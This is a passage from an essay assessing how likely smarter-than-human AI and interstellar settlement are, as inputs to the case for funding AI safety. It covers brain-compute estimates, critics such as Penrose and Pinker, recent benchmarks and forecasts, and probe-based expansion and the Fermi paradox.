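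Many philosophers avoid this conclusion with the self-indication assumption, which makes a hypothesis more probable in proportion to how many people exist if it is true. This raises the odds of the larger future by a factor of 5 × 10^40, which exactly cancels the doomsday argument. MacAskill accepts the assumption and says that his argument still holds, because he is comparing people within one vast future. But the assumption also cancels Hanson's leverage penalty, at least when the mugger's story is weighed against the alternative that he is lying and the world is of normal size. Hanson divides the probability of the story by the number of people in it, and the self-indication assumption multiplies it by the same number. Someone who uses the assumption to defend the probability of a vast future therefore needs another reason not to pay the mugger.

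## Is smarter-than-human AI physically possible, and how likely is it?

People who call smarter-than-human AI an ordinary prediction of accepted science may mean any of four things: no known law of physics forbids it, engineers could work out how to build it, somebody will build it before 2100, or it will go on to far surpass humans. The claim about physics is mainstream almost without qualification, and the claim about engineering is fairly mainstream. Most surveyed experts also expect such AI this century, but serious people disagree, and the survey answers change with the wording of the question. The claim that AI will far surpass humans is not yet mainstream science.

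The argument for spending money on AI safety depends on how likely people are to build smarter-than-human AI this century. If nobody builds it, a donation toward controlling it accomplishes little, however many people might live in the future.

### What the brain proves

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. Unless thinking depends on something outside physics, a physical system can do everything the best human minds do, because the brain is a physical system. This makes the case that human-level AI is possible much stronger than the case for faster-than-light travel, which nobody has ever observed.

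The brain also evolved under constraints that don't apply to machines. It had to fit through a birth canal, run on whatever food could be found, and be made of living cells. Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at billions of cycles a second, roughly ten million times as fast. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, and optical cables are more than a million times faster. A data centre that draws 200 megawatts uses as much power as ten million brains.

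Pocket calculators outran brains decades ago, so speed alone doesn't show skill. It is more useful to compare how much computation a brain performs with how much a machine can. Carlsmith (2020) made the most careful attempt at this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He consulted more than 30 experts and measured computation in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal-type numbers that a computer performs each second.

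In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Carlsmith estimated how much computing power it would take to match the brain, mainly by counting the signals between nerve cells. A brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and an average cell fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce what each signal does, including its contribution to learning, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second (FLOP/s). Carlsmith also considered scaling up from artificial systems that do the work of the retina or the visual cortex, but he gave those estimates less weight, partly because nobody is sure what the relevant part of the visual cortex is doing.

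In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, he concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies use, performs at most about 10^15 low-precision operations a second and draws about 700 watts. The comparison below uses these figures.

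| Computation needed (FLOP/s) | Number of H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (low end of the main method) | 1/100 | 7 watts |
| 10^15 (more likely than not enough) | 1 | 700 watts |
| 10^17 (high end of the main method) | 100 | 70 kilowatts |
| 10^21 (under 10 per cent chance of needing more) | 1,000,000 | 700 megawatts |

The estimates differ by a factor of a hundred million, and chips rarely reach their peak rates. But companies now build very large data centres like the one in the bottom row, so a shortage of hardware is a poor reason to think human-level AI is impossible.

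Software is a better reason for doubt. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is right, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 operations in its first twenty years. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly thirty times as many, yet GPT-4 was plainly worse than a twenty-year-old at many things. On these figures, people learn far more from each operation than GPT-4 did, though the comparison leaves out what evolution built into the brain beforehand.

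Physics eventually limits computing. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. An H100 chip uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation, around 200 million times more. Each operation erases many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than this ratio, but there is no sign that the limit is near human performance.

### Could thinking be beyond a computer?

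The existence proof applies to physical systems in general, and digital computers are only one kind. Three well-known critics have argued that computers lack something human minds have, though they disagree about what it is.

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that mathematical insight cannot consist of following an algorithm. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable, and Penrose argued that mathematicians can nevertheless see that the statement is true. He looked for the source of their insight in physics that nobody has yet discovered. If he is right, no ordinary computer could do everything a mathematician does.

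The usual reply is that people can see that the statement is true only if they know that the system is consistent. Nobody knows that about the enormous system that would describe a mathematician's own reasoning, and mathematicians make mistakes. Penrose's conclusion also wouldn't rule out other kinds of machines. If neurons use unknown physics, engineers who discovered that physics might be able to use it too.

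It has also become harder to believe that lacking this insight would hold machines back in practice. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude and written it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified the 17 million lines of code a day later. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances involving some mathematics he had not fully mastered. A proof in Lean is by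 definition something that a formal system can prove, and so is nearly all published mathematics. Even if Penrose attributed the insight in this case to Alpöge's steering, a machine could surpass every living mathematician at proving such results without ever doing what Penrose says it cannot.

The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, and his written answers convince the people outside that he is fluent. Because the thought experiment assumes that the answers are good, it does not challenge how well a machine could perform. A machine that cured diseases or designed weapons would still have done so even if it understood nothing. The writer Robert Wright, in Yascha Mounk's *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should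 Worry Us*, says that today's systems perform the core functions of the human mind, and that is enough for capability. Searle's argument matters more to whether digital minds would be conscious, which affects how many of the 10^52 lives should count.

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, did doubt how much computers could achieve. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people rely on bodily know-how and a feel for what is relevant, neither of which can be written down as explicit rules. AI researchers of the time were mostly trying to write such rules, and Dreyfus was largely right that this approach would fail, as Wright also notes. The systems that replaced it learn from examples, so their designers don't have to state the rules. Experiments can show whether such systems need a body, and so far the systems have managed much of what Dreyfus thought required one, including ordinary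 conversation.

Of the three, only Penrose argues that no computer could ever match human ability, even in principle, and most scientists do not accept his argument.

### Would machines go on to far exceed us?

Machines that matched people could probably improve further, since it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had produced minds close to the best possible. Chess programs, for example, passed the best human players in the 1990s without slowing down at that level. But many people who expect machines to far surpass us rely on a stronger claim, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion".

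In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt that AI progress will keep accelerating. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Keeping up the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, for example, took about 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. The slowest step also tends to limit the pace of progress, so even a brilliant programmer may have to wait for an experiment to finish or a factory to open. Hardware eventually reaches physical limits. And exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess and Go. Thorstad adds that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

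One reply is that progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if the number of researchers grows fast enough. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that each doubling of their efficiency doubles the research they can do in a month. Progress then speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down if it takes more. For example, if the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, it arrives in 1.5 ÷ 2, or three quarters, of the time. This calculation also gives Thorstad some support. If every doubling took three quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into four times the length of the first, which is impossible. The pattern must therefore end at some point, but the calculation doesn't show whether that happens just above human level or far beyond it.

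Until recently neither side had much direct evidence. From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, and said it was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this conclusion.

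The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from the result puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That is a lot to infer from one doubling. According to Infobae, Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, and METR warned that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders must largely trust METR's assessment. The study does make it hard to maintain that AI contributes nothing to its own improvement. But Thorstad doubted that such a process can sustain itself over many doublings, and a single doubling can't settle that.

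The argument from astronomical stakes also does not require an intelligence explosion. Even if AI took fifty years to overtake the best humans, it would do so this century, although people would have longer to prepare.

### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

A more basic objection is that "smarter than human" has no clear meaning. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted AI doomsday scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, the blogger who answered Matthews's complaint about made-up numbers, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport, and made his case in writing instead, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026).

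Pinker objects to treating intelligence as an amount of power and extrapolating it from animals to dull people to clever people to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism "good at solving some problems but not others", and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replied that his own argument needs nothing so grand. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, later models will be more intelligent again, and nobody has a good argument for placing the ceiling at or just below human level. He also reminded Pinker of his record. In 2023, when chatbots still stumbled over whether someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, Pinker had written that he doubted AI would improve exponentially. (Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated language models, according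 to the Chinese technology site IT之家.)

Alexander then defended the idea of a common factor. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates, birds and AI models. He cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on tests that range from grammar to software engineering. *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 spoof paper he also cited, argues that no machine could be larger than a human because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is clearly larger than a person.

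The common factor is weaker evidence than the joke suggests. It shows that the abilities researchers have tested rise together in the models companies have built, but abilities nobody has found a way to test might not. Alexander's argument works without it, though. Even if intelligence consists of a hundred unrelated skills with no common scale, a machine that beats the best humans at 95 of them would outperform us at nearly all intellectual work, which is enough to count as "smarter-than-human" here.

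The same point answers the technology writer Kevin Kelly. According to The New Atlantis, he holds that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from Notes from the Circus, has a stronger objection to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that went into it. Altman's formula makes sense only if intelligence comes in equal units, whereas saying that one system outperforms another requires only that they can be ranked.

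Pinker is more convincing when he argues that knowledge requires observation and experiment. Thinking alone won't reveal the side effects of a drug nobody has ever taken. But human scientists face the same limit, and an AI that chose better experiments and learned more from each result would outperform them without knowing everything. Pinker's point is therefore a much stronger objection to the idea that an AI could master the world in an afternoon than to the idea that it could do science better than we do.

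Pinker (2026) returned to the argument at length in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote in which an AI exterminates humanity in 2030. He notes with some relish that the year Alexander and his co-writers had considered most likely was six weeks away, though he acknowledges that they had also given later dates as their medians. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, judged the exchange in Rand's voice and asked of Alexander's superhuman machine, "Smarter at what?", a question that had a fairly detailed answer by the end of 2026.

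### What AI could do by the end of 2026

AI has improved fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check. METR measures this progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For the best models, the time horizon has recently doubled about every four months. By May 2026, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tests contained too few tasks that long.

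In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the researchers added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The models did worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

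There are reasons for caution when extrapolating from AI time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens any extrapolation that treats the early increases as equal to later ones. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Tasks in real research were messier, and AI could handle only far shorter ones. The task length at which OpenAI's models succeeded 80 per cent of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than the well-known forecasts implied.

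Scores on two other tests have risen even faster. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, puts a player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score at its release in March 2026 was about 0.5 per cent. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory, it scored 99.9 per cent. The gap shows how much a system can gain from the software around it. The lower score is the fair one for comparing companies' models, but the higher one is more relevant to whether machines can do the task at all.

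FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent fourteen months later, on a corrected set of 43 problems. The organisation that runs the test then said it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

This does not amount to AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra, which he calls the latest frontier model, has become less useful in many ways despite its intelligence. Alexander expects that if models keep improving, they will eventually surpass us even at what they do relatively badly. He may be right, but METR's results leave open how long that would take, because developers cannot easily train a model on judgment when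 nobody can quickly check whether the judgment was good. Still, given the evidence, a sceptic cannot be confident that machines are nowhere near human ability at anything difficult.

### What forecasters expect

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer, published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. On the assumption that it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, in 2047. Because the 2050 date depends on that assumption, the experts' answers imply a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050, half of the 80 per cent.

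Forecasts depend heavily on how smarter-than-human AI is defined. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date for the same chance was 2116. An occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. The researchers evidently had no settled view, and a sceptic may fairly give such dates little weight. The survey also predates most of the progress just described.

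Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, is the best-known dissenter. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. But he has long said that machines will eventually surpass people, and he is working on a different way to get there. If he is right about language models, smarter-than-human AI would arrive later, perhaps by decades, but that could still be before 2100.

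Other sceptics mostly doubt the danger. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* denies that AI is about to exceed human intelligence, but it focuses more on arguing that AI is likelier to save humanity than to destroy it. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, puts extinction by AI in the same category as an alien landing, although he has argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist. At the other extreme, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, as saying that "superintelligence is arriving", but Wang has an interest in saying so because Meta is trying to build it.

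### How low could a careful sceptic go?

A sceptic might distrust all the forecasters and all the benchmarks, and reason only from the field's record. Researchers have pursued human-level AI since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so they have had about 70 years of failure, and 74 years remain until the end of 2100. Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord applied to the hinge of history, gives a chance of success in the remaining years of

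74 ÷ (1 + 70 + 74) ≈ 51 per cent.

That is probably too high, because Laplace's rule assumes the field had an even chance of success in its first year. If we instead assume a first-year chance of 1 in k, the generalised rule gives a chance of success by 2100 of 74 ÷ (k − 1 + 70 + 74).

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of success by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 51 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 30 per cent |
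| 1 in 1,000 | 6 per cent |
| 1 in 74 million | 1 in a million |

Someone who started at 1 in 1,000 and gave even odds that Penrose or some other critic had found a barrier in principle would end up at about 3 per cent. To get that figure, they would have to ignore everything that has happened in AI since 1956 except that it has not yet succeeded, which is hard to justify after the results of 2026. A careful sceptic who gave that evidence some weight could perhaps defend 5 or 10 per cent. Going much lower would require positive knowledge of an obstacle, which no one has produced. To reach one in a million, the sceptic would need to have thought in 1956 that the project had about a 1 in 74 million chance of succeeding in its first year.

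Five per cent is far larger than the mugger's 10^-16. It also has evidence behind it, since the brain shows that smarter-than-human AI is possible and benchmarks show machines approaching that level on at least some kinds of work. The exact figure is a matter of judgment, but replacing the experts' 80 per cent with the sceptic's 5 per cent only divides the expected number of lives by 16.

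## Is settling other stars physically possible, and how likely is it?

Even with smarter-than-human AI, a future of 10^52 lives would require someone or something to reach other stars, because nearly all of those lives would be near them. The journey would violate no known law of physics. Engineers can sketch machines that would make it, but nobody can build them yet, and nobody knows whether our descendants would choose to send them.

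The argument from astronomical stakes could hold even if we sent only self-replicating probes, which are automated spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material at their destination. Most public argument about settling space is about sending people, who need air, food and protection from radiation for the whole trip. A probe could reach a lifeless star, mine an asteroid and build whatever its makers had planned, including computers to run digital minds. Its designers would probably have smarter-than-human AI to help them. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, point out that digital minds carried on board would weigh almost nothing. At 100 terabytes per mind, one gram of diamond that stored data in its carbon atoms could hold the population of Britain.

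### The energy of one kilogram

The kinetic energy of a fast-moving object is (γ − 1)mc², where m is its mass, c is the speed of light, and γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²) for an object moving at speed v. At half the speed of light γ is about 1.155, so one kilogram has

0.155 × 1 × (3 × 10^8)² ≈ 1.4 × 10^16 joules.

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts humanity's power use at about 12 trillion watts, or 3.8 × 10^20 joules a year. At that rate, humanity uses 1.4 × 10^16 joules in about 19 minutes, while the Sun emits that much in 37 trillionths of a second.

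| Speed, as a share of light speed | Energy of 1 kg (joules) | Humanity uses this much in | Time to the nearest star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 × 10^14 | 38 seconds | 42 years |
| 50% | 1.4 × 10^16 | 19 minutes | 8.5 years |
| 80% | 6.0 × 10^16 | 83 minutes | 5.3 years |
| 99% | 5.5 × 10^17 | 13 hours | 4.3 years |

These figures are for a perfectly efficient launcher and a probe that never stops. Even so, they show that the energy needed does not by itself rule out sending a small machine to another star.

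### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg asked whether a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They relied only on known physics and two assumptions about future engineering: that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, and to automate any task they can perform.

The plan starts with a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, made from Mercury. Machines first lay one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power, and a tenth of that power is used to launch rock into space, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram. Half the rock is suitable for collectors, which weigh about four kilograms per square metre and take five years to make and put in place. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so in five years the first square kilometre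 of panels can launch enough material for roughly 670 more. Surrounding the Sun takes 4 × 10^16 square kilometres of collectors, and multiplying the area by 670 in each of six five-year rounds would exceed that. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation, the machines finish taking Mercury apart after 31 years.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the replicator, the part that has to arrive and copy itself, weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. This figure is a guess between two known extremes. A design that the engineer Robert Freitas published in 1980 weighed 500 tonnes and would have taken 500 years to copy itself. An acorn, which Armstrong and Sandberg describe as "in essence a solar powered machine" for building a factory that makes more acorns, weighs about a gram.

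Launching a probe is easier than stopping it, because the launcher can stay at home while the brakes have to travel. Breakthrough Starshot, a privately funded project announced in 2016, planned to push gram-sized probes to a fifth of light speed with lasers, but they would have flown straight past their target. Armstrong and Sandberg use rockets to brake. A rocket must carry fuel to slow down the fuel it has not burned yet, so its mass grows very quickly with its speed. The relativistic rocket equation is

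speed lost = c × tanh(k × ln(m0/m1)),

where m0 and m1 are the masses before and after braking and k is the effective exhaust speed as a fraction of light speed. For a rocket that runs on uranium fission, k is about 0.04. If it brakes from half the speed of light, each tonne of probe delivers about one gram of replicator, so 30 grams needs a probe of about 31 tonnes.

Dust is another danger. A one-milligram grain that hits a probe at half the speed of light releases as much energy as three tonnes of TNT. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive an impact of 800 kilojoules, about the energy of a hand grenade. At 99 per cent of light speed, a particle weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram would exceed that limit. On the longest route, a probe with their assumed cross-section of one square centimetre would meet about 3.4 such particles on average. Only about one probe in 31 would get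 through, so they send 40 to each galaxy, compared with two at lower speeds.

Finally, electromagnetic guns or lasers fire the probes directly at every reachable galaxy, wasting half the energy. A coasting probe uses no fuel, so a distant galaxy takes longer to reach than a near one but requires no more energy. The table below gives the results for three kinds of rocket.

| Rocket | Speed | Launch mass | Greatest distance (light years) | Galaxies reached | Swarm output needed |
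|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

Armstrong and Sandberg say that their most vulnerable assumptions are dust density and rocket efficiency, which both affect the result exponentially. If the fission fuel yields half the energy they assume, the 31-tonne probe grows to about 9,600 tonnes. If the dust is ten times denser, the number of probes needed for one to arrive at 99 per cent of light speed rises from 31 to about 700 trillion. The assumed cross-section of one square centimetre is even harder to believe, because a 35-tonne probe of solid uranium that narrow would be 18 kilometres long. A probe with a more ordinary shape would need a shield, which Armstrong and Sandberg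 mention but do not design. On the other hand, they deliberately leave out ways of braking without fuel, such as a sail that pushes against the magnetic field of the target galaxy.

They also calculate that if the replicator had to weigh 500 tonnes, the fission launch would take 938 years of the swarm's energy output instead of half an hour. That figure covers only energy. With the same ratio of fuel to cargo, the probes would also need about 10^20 kilograms of uranium, some 40,000 times as much as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate Mercury contains.

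Sending probes to every galaxy at once is therefore a fragile plan. Settling the Milky Way is much easier, because slower probes need far less fuel to stop. At a tenth of light speed, the same fission rocket needs only about 12.5 kilograms at launch for each kilogram it delivers. A 500-tonne replicator would then need a probe of about 6,250 tonnes, and launching it at 50 per cent efficiency would take as much energy as humanity now uses in about 15 years. Copies of the first replicator could launch the rest. The probes would still need shielding, because interstellar dust is much denser than dust between galaxies, but each impact would carry about a 1,200th of the energy it would have at 99 per cent of light speed. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so crossing it at this speed takes a million years.

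### The limits that cosmic expansion sets

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so nothing we send will ever reach the most distant galaxies. Ord calculates that light leaving Earth today can reach only the galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years, a region he calls the affectable universe. It contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars and about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe.

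A probe that kept up half the speed of light would get half as far as light, so it could reach one eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies. That is roughly twenty times Armstrong and Sandberg's number for the same launch speed. Most of the difference arises because their probes coast, while Ord's calculation assumes that a probe regains its speed along the way. The expansion of space gradually slows the coasting probes relative to the galaxies they pass, which roughly halves their range. Ord also counts more than twice as many galaxies in a given volume.

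About three galaxies move out of reach every year, which is one part in five billion of the reachable total, and Ord sees little reason to hurry. Waiting a million years would lose us 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a billion years would lose us about 20 per cent. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group will still be reachable. A year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than one part in five billion. Someone who accepts the astronomical stakes therefore has much more reason to make sure that humanity survives to settle space than to settle it early.

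These limits apply if dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, stays constant. In 2025 the DESI survey, which maps the positions of millions of galaxies, found hints that it is weakening, though the evidence was not strong enough to count as a discovery. Ord explains that if the expansion eventually stopped accelerating, there would be no such limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach, although most matter might decay before anyone arrived. If dark energy grew stronger instead, it could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. Either way, the nearest stars would remain within reach for a very long time.

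### The case against

In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith make the most thorough recent case against settling space soon. They point out that nobody knows whether a woman could safely carry a pregnancy in Martian gravity, which is 38 per cent of Earth's, or whether her child would grow up healthy. Martian soil contains toxic perchlorates, the planet's thin atmosphere stops little radiation, and nobody has learned to keep people alive indefinitely in a sealed ecosystem. The Weinersmiths want much more research before anyone tries to found a city.

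These are strong objections to a Martian city this century, but a civilisation with a billion years ahead of it has time to do the research. Probes also avoid the problems of pregnancy and breathable air. Of these dangers, only radiation threatens probes too, because it damages electronics.

In his 2007 essay *The High Frontier, Redux*, the novelist Charles Stross could see no return that would justify the expense of settling other stars. If the Sun were one centimetre from Earth, the nearest star would be about 2.7 kilometres away. Stross considered sending one person there in a capsule of about two tonnes at a tenth of the speed of light. Even with a perfectly efficient engine, speeding up and stopping would take 1.8 × 10^18 joules, nearly two days of humanity's total energy use, and the trip would take 42 years. A ship that could keep a community alive would weigh thousands of times more.

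Stross's calculation counts heavily against sending people, but much less against sending machines. In his novel *Accelerando* (2005), the starship is about the size of a drinks can and its crew are digital minds. Ord agrees that journeys between galaxies would be particularly difficult for biological travellers.

A better objection to probes is that nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw materials. Some 3D printers can make many of their own plastic parts, but not their motors or chips, and chip factories depend on thousands of suppliers. The only system known to turn ore into spacecraft is the world's industrial economy, and a probe would have to do the same work alone, starting with rock. Bacteria and acorns prove that matter can copy itself, just as the brain proves that matter can think, but they are weaker evidence that a probe could do so, because a bacterium grows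 in water that already contains its nutrients and does not have to build a rocket.

The smallest workable replicator might therefore weigh far more than 500 tonnes. If it weighed a million tonnes, launching one at a tenth of light speed would take about 30,000 years of humanity's present energy use, far more than we could supply, but only about a tenth of a second of the swarm's output. A heavy replicator would make settlement slower to begin and require much more energy, but settlement would still be possible. If no automated system of any size could copy itself, only people and the industries they brought with them could spread from star to star.

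Probes also have to work when they arrive. The two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, kept working for more than 45 years, about as long as it would take to reach the nearest star at a tenth of light speed. A trip to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would take five million years at half the speed of light, and nobody knows how to make electronics last that long. Ord suggests that such probes could repair themselves and travel in groups. Both ideas are reasonable, but nobody has tested either on anything like this timescale.

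### Would anyone send them?

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that once a civilisation is rich enough, it takes only one willing group to start settling space. They mention space enthusiasts, religious groups, people escaping an oppressive government, and utilitarians who want to spread value across the universe. A government that wanted to stop all of them might send out its own probes to police other galaxies.

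*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that exponential growth may not be sustainable for any intelligent species, including ours. That is a good reason to doubt that a civilisation could keep doubling its energy use for millions of years. But Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm needs only a few decades of rapid growth, and a slow-growing civilisation could launch a single probe whenever it had energy to spare.

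Politics may be a bigger obstacle. A 35-tonne probe at half the speed of light carries as much energy as about 120,000 megatons of TNT, far more than all the world's nuclear weapons, so any government would want to control who could launch one. A government that lasted long enough could prevent settlement altogether. Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes would add little to the astronomical stakes, because galaxies containing only police probes contain no lives. Someone would have to want to fill those galaxies with minds, and not everyone who launches a probe would want that.

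### The silent sky

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues about aliens, "Where are they?" Most published estimates of the time needed to settle the whole Milky Way are around ten million years, about a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Armstrong and Sandberg's results make the question harder to answer, because aliens could also have come from other galaxies. Probes that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies, and probes that set out five billion years ago at 99 per cent of light speed could have reached us from 388 million.

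*Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) lists several possible reasons we haven't detected aliens. Intelligent life may be rare or short-lived, rapid expansion through the galaxy may be too difficult or unsustainable, or aliens may already be here but hidden from us. We should lower our estimate of our own chances of settling other stars if the reason is that expansion is too difficult or unsustainable, but we have no reason to if it is that intelligent life rarely begins.

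Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the lack of any sign of other civilisations should not surprise anyone. People usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets that develop life, and how long a detectable civilisation lasts. They tend to enter a single best guess for each factor. The paper illustrates the problem with an invented example in which nine factors could each lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the average values gives each star a one in a billion chance of having a civilisation, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100, and the chance that it has none is 4 × 10^-44. But several factors might be much lower than average at once, and when the calculation includes the full range of possibilities,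 the chance of an empty galaxy is 21 per cent.

The real factors are far more uncertain, especially the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. Sandberg and colleagues represent that chance with a distribution whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. The table gives their results.

| | Alone in the Milky Way | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| From published estimates of each factor | 30% | 10% |
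| From the authors' own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| The same, after allowing for the silence | 53–99.6% | 39–85% |

The lower end of each range in the last row is based only on the absence of radio signals from nearby stars, and the upper end is based on the fact that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy.

Sandberg and colleagues conclude that our failure to detect alien civilisations is only weak evidence that we will soon die out or that interstellar travel is impossible. It mainly lowers their estimate of how often life begins, because that was the factor they knew least about. Their estimate of how long civilisations last falls by at most about half. Their conclusion would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the origins of life and intelligence to less than seven orders of magnitude.

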